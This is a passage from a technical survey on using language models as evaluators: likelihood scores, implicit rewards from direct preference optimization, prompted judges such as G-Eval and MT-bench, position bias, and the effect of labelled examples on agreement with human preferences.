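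The dialogue data include 124 conversations, so the sampling error on a correlation over whole dialogues is at least about 0.09, and a gap of 0.408 is too large to be chance. The gap is much less consistent on single turns, where text-davinci-003 did worse than text-davinci-001 on most aspects but better on fluency (0.37 against 0.16). On SummEval, text-davinci-003 was slightly ahead on average. Training on human feedback therefore did not make the probabilities worse for every purpose, and Fu and colleagues leave open why it did so much harm on whole dialogues. The comparison also cannot show what tuning does to a base model, because both models are tuned.

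The wording of the question also had a large effect. With text-curie-001, a smaller model, asking whether a response was interesting gave a correlation of 0.31 with human ratings of interest. Asking whether it was interesting, engaging, specific, correct and relevant raised the correlation with those same ratings to 0.51. The raters may have had a broader idea of "interesting" than the word suggests, or the longer question may just work better with this model.

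### Why probable is not the same as good

As Stiennon and colleagues pointed out, a language model's training rewards it for giving probability to every human example, including the poor ones. The training also doesn't distinguish serious errors from harmless ones. Suppose a summary has the wrong weekday for a meeting, and the model gives the wrong day a probability of 0.1 and the right one 0.6. The error lowers the summary's log-probability by 1.8. Using "commence" (0.01) where most people would write "start" (0.3) lowers it by 3.4, so the likelihood score favours a summary with the wrong day over one that has the right day but uses "commence".

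Safe but empty replies have an advantage for a related reason. A detailed answer can take thousands of equally good forms, and the probability is split among them. A stock reply such as "It depends on your situation" has few variants and suits many questions, so it can be more probable than any single detailed answer, even if the model gives detailed answers far more probability as a group.

Length normalisation reduces the bias towards short answers but can reward repetition. The four-token answer from the first example had a mean of −0.75. If the answer is written out twice, the model can easily predict the second copy. If each token in that copy has a probability of 0.95, the mean of the doubled answer is −0.40. This is better than both the original and the eight-token answer at −0.51, though nobody would prefer the doubled answer. Stiennon and colleagues mention a similar problem in text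 generation, where methods that search for highly probable text can produce repetition.

The same team's results also show that likelihood can agree with people less often than random guessing when one text comes from a model and the other from a person. In their final evaluations, every model wrote summaries by always taking the most probable next token. People compared these summaries with ones that Reddit users had written for their own posts, and they preferred the summaries from a large model with only supervised tuning 43% of the time. A summary written this way is almost always more probable, according to the model that wrote it, than a person's summary of the same post. Scoring the pairs by that model's likelihood would therefore have favored its own summary nearly every time and agreed with people on only about 43% of pairs.

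Yet the team took the most probable token because this gave better summaries than sampling more randomly. Probability is therefore useful for comparing texts that one model might write, where an improbable token is often a mistake, but it is a poor guide when the texts come from different writers, because a person's unusual word is often deliberate. Preference datasets contain both kinds of comparison, and likelihood scoring should do better on pairs from a single model, provided the model has not been trained on preferences.

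Stiennon and colleagues also used log-probability directly to predict people's choices between summaries, along with simple metrics such as ROUGE. Their reward model predicted the choices better.

### Likelihood bias and attempts to correct it

Likelihood bias is the tendency to overrate a text because it is probable for reasons unrelated to its quality. One such reason is that the text resembles what the model saw in training. Fu and colleagues' results for three versions of BARTScore show how strong this effect can be:

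| | Coherence of news summaries | Whole dialogues, average |
|---|---|---|
| BART without further training | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| BART trained on news summaries | 0.43 | −0.09 |
| BART trained on news summaries and paraphrases | 0.43 | −0.14 |

Training on news summaries made BART's probabilities a much better guide to the quality of news summaries, even though the training involved no ratings or comparisons. For conversations, higher probabilities after the same training went with slightly lower quality. SummEval's summaries cover articles from the news collection used in training, so it favours the trained versions.

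Scoring by probability is also biased towards copying. A model given an article assigns high probability to the article's own sentences, so a summary that repeats them scores well. For news articles, Stiennon and colleagues' labellers preferred the first three sentences of the article to the reference summary. For Reddit posts, people rated summaries made by simple copying poorly. A preference for copying would therefore raise a model's agreement with people on news and lower it on Reddit, and the SummEval correlations may partly reflect this preference.

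Yuan and colleagues tried three ways of changing the formula's weights to correct for common phrasing. One ignored very common words such as "the", one gave more weight to words that appear in few documents, and one weighted each token by its prior probability. None did better than equal weights, which suggests that the bias does not come mainly from individual common words. In the weekday example, the important word and the unimportant one might both be rare, and no fixed weight per word could separate them.

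Another way to limit the effect of length is to control the data instead of correcting the score. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose human-written summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long. Their models still learned to write longer summaries than people had, and controlling for length reduced people's preference for the summaries from models trained on human feedback by about 5 percentage points.

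### Scores from the ratio of two models

A further correction is to compare two models. If a response is probable only because its phrasing is common, both models will find it probable, and dividing one probability by the other cancels the effect. What remains is how much more one model favours the response than the other does:

r(x, y) = β × ln [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that a trained model assigns to response y after request x, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a reference model assigns to it, usually the same model before that training. The positive constant β sets the scale.

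The formula comes from reinforcement learning with human feedback. There, Stiennon and colleagues' penalty for drifting from the starting model was β × ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. With this penalty subtracted from the reward, the best possible solution takes each response's starting probability, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

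Solving for r gives the ratio formula plus β × ln Z(x). The rescaling factor Z(x) depends on the request but not on the response, so this extra term cancels when we compare two responses to the same request. If training had worked perfectly, we could therefore recover the difference between their rewards from the two models' probabilities alone.

The ratio can reverse the ranking that likelihood scores give. Suppose the probabilities in the first example came from a trained model, and the reference model assigned a probability of 0.7 to each token of the short answer and 0.5 to each token of the long answer.

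| | Four-token answer | Eight-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, trained model | −3.00 | −4.09 |
| Log-probability, reference model | −1.43 | −5.55 |
| Difference | −1.57 | +1.46 |

The trained model still assigns the short answer a higher probability than the long one, but training lowered the short answer's probability and raised the long answer's. With β = 1, the long answer scores 3.03 higher, which the earlier reward-model formula converts to a 95% chance that a person prefers it. With β = 0.1, the chance is 58%. Changing β affects how confident the prediction is, but never which answer is predicted.

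Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the formula for training. It puts the ratio into the reward model's formula and adjusts the language model directly, so that the responses people preferred get the higher ratio. This avoids building a separate reward model and then running reinforcement learning. The finished model can write responses and, together with its reference, score them. Researchers call this score an implicit reward, and the score from a reward model with its own output layer an explicit reward.

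This kind of implicit reward is not a zero-shot prediction of the labels used in training, because the model has learned from them. A base model has no earlier version to serve as the reference, but researchers have derived a reward from next-token training.

### Why implicit rewards generalize poorly

Several teams noticed that implicit rewards are less accurate than explicit ones on new data. This is surprising because both can be trained from the same language model, on the same labels, with the same objective. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, investigated the cause.

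Razin and colleagues first examined other researchers' suggestion that a model with an implicit reward might be held back by having to generate responses as well as judge them, because writing a correct solution is often harder than checking one. They proved that this need not hold it back. A model can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ while its chance of writing a correct response grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). If δ and β both equal 1, a model with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct response could learn to rank all responses correctly while that chance stays below three in a billion.

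An experiment gave results consistent with the proof. The team used graphs, which are points joined by lines, and tested whether a proposed route visited every point once and returned to its start. Such a route is hard to find but easy to check. They trained both kinds of reward on a language model with one billion parameters. On new graphs, the implicit reward scored the valid route higher in 99.3% of pairs and the explicit reward did so in 98.0%, but the model with the implicit reward generated no valid routes.

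Razin and colleagues traced the problem to the implicit reward's dependence on the probabilities of particular tokens. The probabilities at each position must add up to 1, so if training makes "certainly" more likely at the start of a reply, another token, perhaps "sure", must become less likely. In their analysis, raising the reward of one response can leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. An explicit reward model instead calculates its score from the hidden representation, the list of numbers into which the network condenses the request and response. Two responses with the same meaning often have similar representations, so learning that one is good also raises the score of the other.

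They then trained both kinds of reward on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences between chatbot responses, starting from six instruction-tuned models with between one and eight billion parameters. They tested accuracy on new responses from the same dataset, on paraphrased or translated versions of those responses, and on mathematics and coding problems. The explicit rewards more often had the higher accuracy on the original, paraphrased and translated responses, but the implicit rewards did about as well or better on mathematics and code. The weakness of implicit rewards therefore shows mainly when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same.

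These experiments tested rewards learned from labels, but the plain likelihood score of a model not trained on labels depends on particular tokens in the same way. Razin and colleagues also tested a reward that avoids this dependence without adding an output layer. They asked the language model whether a response was good and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. After training on the same labels, this reward generalized much like an explicit reward.

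## Asking the model which response is better

A prompted judge answers a question about the responses, so its verdict depends less directly on the probability it assigns to their wording. The researcher writes the question, includes one or two responses in the prompt, and reads the answer from the generated text or from the probabilities of the answer tokens. With two responses, researchers often ask twice, once in each order, because many judges change their verdict when the order is swapped.

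### Writing the question

In their default comparison prompt, Zheng and colleagues told the judge to act impartially and choose the assistant that better followed the user's instructions. They asked it to consider the responses' helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard their order, their length and the assistants' names. The judge had to write a short explanation and then give its verdict in double square brackets, as A, B, or C for a tie, so that a program could extract it.

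A model needs more context to compare responses in a longer conversation. In one MT-bench conversation, the user asked for ideas for turning artworks into activities for children, then for a plan for the second idea. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the two parts of the conversation in separate prompts, it looked up the second idea in the wrong assistant's list and marked down the assistant that had followed the instruction. GPT-4 made far fewer such mistakes when the researchers put both full conversations into one prompt.

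Instead of comparing two responses, the judge can score one at a time, from 1 to 10 in Zheng and colleagues' version. Scoring requires fewer judgments when there are many models. Six models form 15 pairs, so comparing all their answers to MT-bench's 80 two-part questions takes 2,400 comparisons, or 4,800 if each pair is shown in both orders, while scoring the answers takes 960 judgments. But the judge can easily give two responses of similar quality the same score, which leaves a tie.

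### Reading the answer

The simplest way to get the verdict is to have the judge write it, but weak judges often fail to follow the required format. When Zheng and colleagues tried their own model Vicuna-13B as a judge, between 22.5% and 78.8% of its outputs were unusable, depending on the prompt. It would write, for example, "Answer A is better than answer B", which their program could not read. A written verdict also doesn't show how close the decision was, since a judge that gives A a probability of 51% usually writes the same letter as one that gives it 99%.

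Token probabilities avoid both problems. The simplest version uses the probability of "Yes" in answer to a yes-or-no question about one response, as Fu and colleagues did for dialogues. Gallego (2023), in *ZYN*, used

score = exp(v_yes) / (exp(v_yes) + exp(v_no))

where v_yes and v_no are the logits of the two tokens, the raw values that a model computes before converting them into probabilities. The result equals the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Gallego used such scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, with no preference labels. In early experiments he had used the "Yes" logit alone, but training that raised it also raised the logits of related tokens, including "No", and the reward stopped guiding the model.

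Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation*, added up the probabilities of different spellings of each answer, such as "Yes" and "yes". OpenAI disclosed only the five most probable tokens, so an answer could be missing, and they therefore used the larger of p(yes) and 1 − p(no) as the score. Since p(yes) and p(no) cannot add up to more than 1, p(yes) is never larger than 1 − p(no), and the score depends only on p(no).

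Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.3 to "Yes", 0.2 to "No", and the remaining 0.5 to words that might begin a longer answer. Gallego's formula gives 0.6, while Chen and colleagues' gives 0.8. The results are nearly equal when almost all the probability is on "Yes" and "No".

Chen and colleagues tested their score on summaries of 20 SummEval articles. Its correlation with human ratings, averaged over the four aspects, was 0.38 for text-davinci-003 but only 0.05 for the older text-davinci-001. Fu and colleagues had instead scored summaries by their likelihood under tuned models, including text-davinci-001, and these models averaged 0.39 on the same four aspects. The older model's probabilities for the summaries seem to have been much more informative than its answers to a question about them. A prompted judge must understand the question and connect its answer to the text, so a bad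 result does not show that the model cannot tell good text from bad. Training on human feedback may have improved text-davinci-003's answers, but OpenAI had also built the two models on different base models.

### G-Eval's weighted score

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, applied the idea to scores with more than two values. Their method has four steps:

1. The researchers describe the task and define the aspect to be rated, for example coherence on a scale from 1 to 5.
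2. The model writes its own list of evaluation steps from that description.
3. The researchers add the article and the summary, and end the prompt with a form in which only the score is missing.
4. They average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability that the model gives it.

As a formula:

score = Σ p(s) × s

Liu and colleagues introduced the weighting because models nearly always answer in whole numbers, even when asked for decimals, and often give most texts the same number. In this invented example, the most probable score is 3 for both summaries, but the weighted scores differ:

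| | Probability of 2 | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| Summary B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.8 |

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's token probabilities, so the team had GPT-4 answer 20 times and used the share of answers that gave each score instead. With 20 answers for each of the two summaries above, A would score higher about 98% of the time.

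On SummEval, G-Eval's weighted GPT-4 scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, against 0.417 for GPTScore's likelihood scores. By the same bell-curve estimate as for likelihood scores, G-Eval ordered about 68% of pairs as people did and GPTScore about 64%. Weighting raised GPT-4's correlation only slightly, from 0.502 to 0.514, but raised text-davinci-003's from 0.346 to 0.401.

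Kendall's tau for GPT-4 fell from 0.446 to 0.418 when Liu and colleagues added the weighting. This rank correlation is based on counting the pairs that two raters put in the same order and the pairs they put in the opposite order. They attribute the drop to ties, which count as neither. Whole-number scores leave many close pairs tied, so a judge can do better on this measure by giving difficult pairs the same score.

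Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the weighted average with the single most probable answer for four models. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. On RewardBench, a dataset of about 3,000 pairs with a known preferred response, GPT-4o's most probable scores on a scale from 1 to 9 were tied for 17% of pairs. The weighted average favoured the preferred response in 72% of those ties. With 99 possible scores, 20% of pairs were still tied. The average helps less when the judge first writes out its reasoning, because the judge then tends to put most of its probability on one answer.

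Asking a model to state its probabilities is a poor substitute for reading them directly. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Yang (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rate 96,800 journal articles on a four-point scale. The experts' scores for individual articles no longer existed, so Thelwall and Yang compared the model's scores with the average for each article's university department. Weighting the scores by token probabilities slightly raised the correlation, while asking the model for the percentage chance of each score lowered it substantially. They also note that Google's Gemini provided no token probabilities, which limits where the method can be used.

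### Swapping the order and combining the answers

Suppose a judge compares responses A and B twice. It gives the first-listed response a probability of 0.7 when A is first, and 0.6 when B is first.

| | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the first response is better | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Probability that A is better | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Written verdict | A | B |

Averaging the probabilities for A gives (0.7 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.55, a narrow win for A. If the researcher instead requires the same winner in both orders, the result is a tie. Only averaging takes into account that the judge gave its preferred response a higher probability the first time (0.7 for A) than the second (0.6 for B).

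The judge gave the first position 0.65 on average, 0.15 more than an unbiased judge would. Averaging over the two orders removes this bias if it is equally strong in both. The judge's preference for A is still weak, and on pairs like this one we should not expect the judge to agree with people much more often than a coin flip would.

Zheng and colleagues also describe asking only once, with the order chosen at random, which takes less compute. Over many comparisons, each system is listed first about equally often, so position does not systematically favour either. Individual verdicts remain as unreliable as before. In the example, the winner would depend entirely on which order was used. Random order is therefore adequate for ranking systems, but it lowers the agreement rate on individual pairs.

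### Comparisons against single scores

Wang and colleagues tested three ways of asking: scoring each response separately, scoring both in one prompt, and choosing between them directly. When the judge saw two responses, they tested both orders. The table shows accuracy without written reasoning on the MT-bench pairs whose human labels were unanimous, counting a tie as half a point.

| | Separate scores | Both scores in one prompt | Direct choice |
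|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most probable answer | 80.5% | 86.5% | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o, weighted average | 83.2% | 86.8% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, most probable answer | 71.9% | 82.4% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, weighted average | 81.5% | 81.2% | 76.5% |
| Mistral-7B, most probable answer | 66.2% | 79.8% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-7B, weighted average | 74.0% | 80.4% | 65.5% |

GPT-4o did better when it saw both responses. The two small models did worst when they had to choose directly. Mistral's 51.5% is about what a judge would get by always choosing the same position, since every pair would then be a tie. Its weighted average was 14 points higher, so its probabilities contained information that its written choices did not. Asking for both scores in one prompt worked well for all three models, and the results depended little on how the researchers read the answer.

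This may explain why early results on comparisons were discouraging. Chen and colleagues expected ChatGPT to be more reliable at comparing two texts than at scoring each from 0 to 100, but its comparisons matched human judgments less closely than its scores did. They suggest that ChatGPT judged most of the texts unsatisfactory and had difficulty choosing between two bad ones.

When a model scores responses one at a time, there is no order to swap, but its scores can be very stable without being accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had Llama-3-8B score 300 responses three times each. It gave 97.3% of them the same score all three times, but its scores correlated at only 0.28 with the average human score. The nine human raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with each other, so noise in the human scores cannot explain the gap. The responses came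 from a very small GPT-2 model, and the result may not carry over to better responses or stronger judges.

### The MT-bench and Chatbot Arena study

The best-known figures on how often prompted language models agree with human judges come from Zheng and colleagues' 2023 study. The study used MT-bench answers from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and the base model LLaMA-13B. Each of the 58 labellers judged at least 20 questions, and the researchers asked them to use the tie button sparingly. GPT-4 compared every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie if its verdict changed. They also had GPT-4 score each answer separately.

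| Agreement with a human labeller | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| First turn: GPT-4, comparisons | 66% | 85% |
| First turn: GPT-4, single scores | 60% | 85% |
| First turn: another person | 63% | 81% |
| Second turn: GPT-4, comparisons | 66% | 85% |
| Second turn: GPT-4, single scores | 59% | 84% |
| Second turn: another person | 67% | 82% |

Random guessing would give 33% agreement with ties included and 50% without them. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other. Its 4-point lead over human-human agreement on first turns without ties is slightly less than twice the sampling error. Even if the lead is real, a judge can exceed human-human agreement by predicting the popular choice.

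For Chatbot Arena, the team sampled about 3,000 votes and compared them with the verdicts of three judges. Without ties, GPT-4 matched 87% of the votes, Claude 84% and GPT-3.5 83%, which makes the three look almost equally good. The numbers of votes behind these rates differ a lot:

| Judge | All votes | Agreement with ties | Votes left without ties | Agreement without ties | Matching choices as a share of all votes |
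|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3,066 | 64% | 1,944 | 87% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 | 3,061 | 54% | 1,567 | 83% | 42% |
| Claude | 3,062 | 53% | 1,475 | 84% | 40% |

The figures without ties exclude every pair that the person or the judge called a tie, and every pair that the judge judged inconsistently. The number of human ties is nearly the same for all three judges, so the differences in how many votes remain come from the judges' own ties and inconsistent verdicts. GPT-3.5 gave a usable verdict on 377 fewer votes than GPT-4, and Claude on 469 fewer. Inconsistent verdicts are more common on close pairs, so the weaker judges' rates probably come from an easier set of comparisons. GPT-4 leads by 3 to 4 percentage points without ties and by 10 to 11 with them. Across all votes, GPT-4 picked the same winner as the person 13 to 15 points more often than the other judges did.

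The same selection complicates the MT-bench comparison between GPT-4 and people. On first turns, removing ties cut the votes used to compare GPT-4 with people from 1,343 to 859, and those used to compare people with each other from 721 to 479, about a third in both cases. But the researchers removed pairs on which GPT-4 contradicted itself, and they had no such check for the labellers, who did not vote again with the order swapped. The 85% and the 81% therefore come from different sets of pairs.

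Agreement also depended on which models wrote the answers. With ties excluded, GPT-4 matched people about 70% of the time for pairs of models with similar win rates, and nearly 100% of the time for the most unequal pairs. The six models were as different as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, so an average over them includes many easy comparisons. A developer comparing two versions of the same chatbot should expect agreement closer to 70%.

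### Position bias in the 2023 judges

Zheng and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and Vicuna about business etiquette in Japan. GPT-4 called whichever answer came first more detailed, and each of its explanations sounds reasonable when read alone. It praised the coverage of dress and language when GPT-3.5's answer came first, and the coverage of titles and eye contact when Vicuna's did.

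To measure the bias, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 first-turn questions twice and asked three judges to compare each pair of answers in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first | Favoured the second | Unusable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

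This test is deliberately hard, because two answers from one model are often about equally good. But difficulty alone cannot explain the results, because a judge that could not tell which answer was better should pick the first and second positions equally often, and all three judges strongly favoured the first.

Part of Claude-v1's bias was toward the name "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, its consistency rose to 56.2%, and it then favoured the second answer more often than the first. A shorter prompt that left out the warning against position bias and some other instructions reduced GPT-4's consistency only from 65.0% to 62.5%, a difference of two questions out of 80, so the warning seems to have had little effect. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%.

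GPT-4's consistency was much higher when the answers differed clearly. It was 67.5% when comparing GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, 73.8% with Vicuna-13B, and 98.8% with LLaMA-13B. Judges were also consistent on 86% of mathematics and coding questions, but on only 42% of writing questions and 36% of humanities questions. Despite this consistency, they were often confidently wrong on mathematics.

### How far position bias persists

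Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, repeated the MT-bench comparison with 21 judges, some released as late as March 2026. Excluding ties, the judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of pairs, no better than GPT-4 in 2023. The team also measured how often 17 of the judges changed their verdict when the two answers swapped positions, on both MT-bench and JudgeBench, a harder set whose labels record which answer is correct.

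| Judge | MT-bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Average of 17 judges | 9.9% | 17.3% |

The fairest comparison from 2023 is GPT-4's result on the three pairs of different models, where it changed about 20% of its verdicts. Position bias has therefore become much weaker in the best judges, but several small models are still unreliable on hard questions. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so the models might do better in ordinary use.

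They also report how far the first response's share of wins is from 50%, which ranges from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. If every verdict named a winner, the 18.9% of Qwen's verdicts that changed could move that share by at most 0.095, so ties or something else must be affecting this measure. The rates in the table are easier to interpret.

Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the order of the answers stays the same. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two judges compared answers to 80 prompts ten times in a fixed order. Verdicts flipped 6% to 8% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 3% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5. A judge that changes 4% of its verdicts after a swap may therefore have almost no position bias.

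On other tasks, judges change their verdict after a swap much more often than on MT-bench. In *FiRE* (2026), a benchmark for ranking machine translations, judges of English–Chinese translations kept their verdict in only about 66% of cases on average, though reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 were generally steadier. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers chatbot responses with advertising, eight judges changed their verdict 31% of the time on average, and even the best did so 24% of the time. On one dataset in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 78.7% of pairs.

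The direction of the bias also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 showed an order effect on 908 pairs of SummEval summaries. It chose the second summary in both orders for 794 pairs and the first in both orders for one. Brocai and Becker (2026) found in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that the direction can reverse for the same model. Of GPT-5.4-mini's inconsistent verdicts, 97% favoured the first text when it compared how easy school texts were to understand, and 97% favoured the second when it compared student essays. Researchers therefore cannot measure a judge's bias on one dataset and use that measurement to correct its verdicts on another.

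Brocai and Becker also examined which pairs produced inconsistent verdicts. For the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict on 66% of the pairs that teachers had rated closest and on 96% of those rated furthest apart. Inconsistency on close pairs matters less for rankings than for single labels, because a tie between two similar texts hardly changes their ranks. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, kept its verdict on only 22% of all pairs, yet its ranking of the texts had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking. GPT-5.4-nano kept 78% of its verdicts and reached 0.69. Across 12 combinations of judge and dataset, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on the furthest pairs, but only 0.25 with consistency on the closest pairs. For predicting individual preference labels, though, close pairs count as much as any others, and a judge that is inconsistent on them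 cannot reliably predict their labels.

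## Adding instructions, reasoning and labelled examples to the prompt

Researchers can try to raise a judge's agreement with people without training it by giving it more detailed instructions, asking it to reason before answering, or showing it pairs that people have already labelled. For instruction-tuned judges, the gains have mostly been small, and examples have sometimes lowered agreement.

### What an example can convey

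Suppose a prompt contains three pairs of summaries, each followed by the number of the summary a person preferred, and the person chose the shorter one every time. A model could learn that it should answer "1" or "2", that the task is to compare summaries, or that this person likes short summaries. Only the last of these is about the person's taste. The model could also pick up an irrelevant pattern, such as the answer usually being "1".

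Researchers can find out what a model has learned by changing the examples and checking whether its predictions change:

| Change to the examples | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Replace the labels with random ones | Whether the labels matter, beyond the format and the task |
| Reverse the labels | Whether the model follows labels that contradict its own preferences |
| Use another annotator's examples | Whether the model learns one person's taste |
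| Change how often each answer occurs | Whether the model copies the frequencies |

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested random and reversed example labels on open models from the Llama and Falcon families, using nine classification tasks. Min and colleagues had earlier concluded that random labels barely reduce accuracy. Kossen and colleagues found that if a model did better than guessing with correct labels, random labels almost always lowered the probability it gave to the right answers. This effect was often hard to see in accuracy, and it grew with the number of examples. With reversed labels, the models learned to give reversed answers more often than chance, but they were less certain than with normal labels, however many examples they saw.

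The same team also had models identify which of two team members had written a private message, a task no model could have learned in training. Almost all the models did better than guessing, so examples can teach a model an entirely new pattern, and an annotator's personal taste is such a pattern.

Preference labels may be harder to learn from than other labels. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, trained reward models to read a user's earlier choices before scoring new responses. Reversing those choices in the prompt changed only 14% of the initially correct predictions. The models still used the examples in some way, since on one dataset a Qwen-based reward model's training accuracy was 48% without examples and 97% with them. The researchers suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions a user had asked before. Higher agreement after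 adding examples is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anyone's preferences, though a prompted judge without this training might behave differently.

### Google's PaLM 2 labellers

In 2023, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google tested all three additions on preference labels for *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024). They wanted to replace human labels with a model's labels in reinforcement learning, so they looked for the prompt that produced labels closest to people's. They used PaLM 2 models that Google had tuned on instructions but not trained with reinforcement learning. They tested the prompts on 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons for each of three tasks: OpenAI's Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpful dialogues and Anthropic's harmless dialogues.

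The prompt began with either a base instruction, which asked which response was better, or a detailed one resembling the guidelines that human annotators receive. Any labelled examples came next, followed by the new pair. The researchers picked the examples by hand to cover a range of topics. They read the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2", repeated this with the two responses swapped, and averaged the results. To add reasoning, they had the model explain which response was better and appended its explanation to the prompt before reading the probabilities.

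| Prompt for the largest model | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no examples | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Base, 1 example | 76.0% | 67.1% | 71.7% |
| Base, 2 examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Base with reasoning, no examples | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed, no examples | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, 1 example | 76.2% | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| Detailed, 2 examples | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
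| Detailed, 8 examples | 69.8% | – | – |
| Detailed with reasoning, no examples | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed with reasoning, 1 example | 77.4% | 67.4% | 69.9% |
| Detailed with reasoning, 2 examples | 76.8% | 67.4% | 69.2% |

Many of these differences are too small to interpret. If two prompts lead to different predictions on 10% of the pairs, the difference between their agreement rates has a sampling error of about half a percentage point. The drop from 76.1% to 75.7% on summaries could easily be chance, unlike the fall from 77.4% to 69.8% with eight examples. Even the longest prompts fitted within the model's input limit, so no text was cut off.

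To check whether they had picked bad examples, Lee and colleagues repeated the one-example test on summaries ten times, with a different random example each time. The best run reached 76.1% agreement, the same as with no example.

Examples helped only on harmlessness, where two of them raised agreement by 2.7 points. Lee and colleagues' text puts the gain of their best prompt at 1.7 points, which does not match their table. They suggest that PaLM 2 already understood the other two tasks, so the examples only distracted it. Harmlessness labels may depend more on conventions that examples can show, such as how to rank a blunt refusal against a cautious answer. But the team did not randomize or reverse the labels, so the gain could also have come from the examples' format or their balance of answers. Even on harmlessness, examples did not help when the model reasoned before answering.

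Higher agreement also did not guarantee a better reward model. The team trained one reward model on labels from the base prompt and another on labels from the detailed prompt with reasoning. The second set of labels matched human labels more often, but the reward model trained on it matched new human labels 74.2% of the time, against 77.9% for the first. People still preferred the summaries from the system trained with the second reward model.

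### Whether 78% matches human agreement

Lee and colleagues compared their best agreement on summaries, 78.0%, with the 73% to 77% that Stiennon and colleagues had measured between people, and concluded that PaLM 2 does well in absolute terms. But the figures cover different kinds of comparisons. For summaries, Lee and colleagues kept only those that the annotator had rated confidently (1, 2, 8 or 9 on the nine-point scale). This filter removed most of their sample, which was 15% of the training data, or at most about 14,000 comparisons by their own count. The human figures leave out only the comparisons on which someone was indifferent.

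Confident labels are easier for both people and models to predict. Similarly, the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study agreed more often on easy comparisons than on hard ones. Two people would therefore probably agree on more than 77% of the filtered pairs, so PaLM 2 may have fallen short of human-human agreement on them. Even if it reached that level, the human ceiling is usually higher.

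The reward models that the team trained on human labels better indicate how much room for improvement remained. The team built them from the smallest PaLM 2 model and tested them on held-out pairs.

| | Largest model, best prompt | Smallest model, trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78.0% | 79.3% |
| Helpfulness | 69.1% | 76.0% |
| Harmlessness | 72.1% | 72.1% |

The two columns report results on different pairs, and the team mentions no confidence filter for the held-out summaries, so small differences mean little, but the 7-point gap on helpfulness is too large to dismiss. The helpfulness labels contain regularities that a much smaller model could learn from data but that none of the prompts got the largest model to apply. On harmlessness, two examples were enough for the largest model to do as well as the trained one.

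### Larger and newer judges

The size of the model mattered far more than the wording of the prompt. Lee and colleagues used the detailed prompt with reasoning to compare three sizes of PaLM 2 on summaries:

| Model | Agreement with people | Chose the same position in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 62.7% | 56% |
| Small | 73.8% | 21% |
| Large | 78.0% | 18% |

When a model chose the same position twice, it was nearly always the first position for the large model and the second for the two smaller ones.

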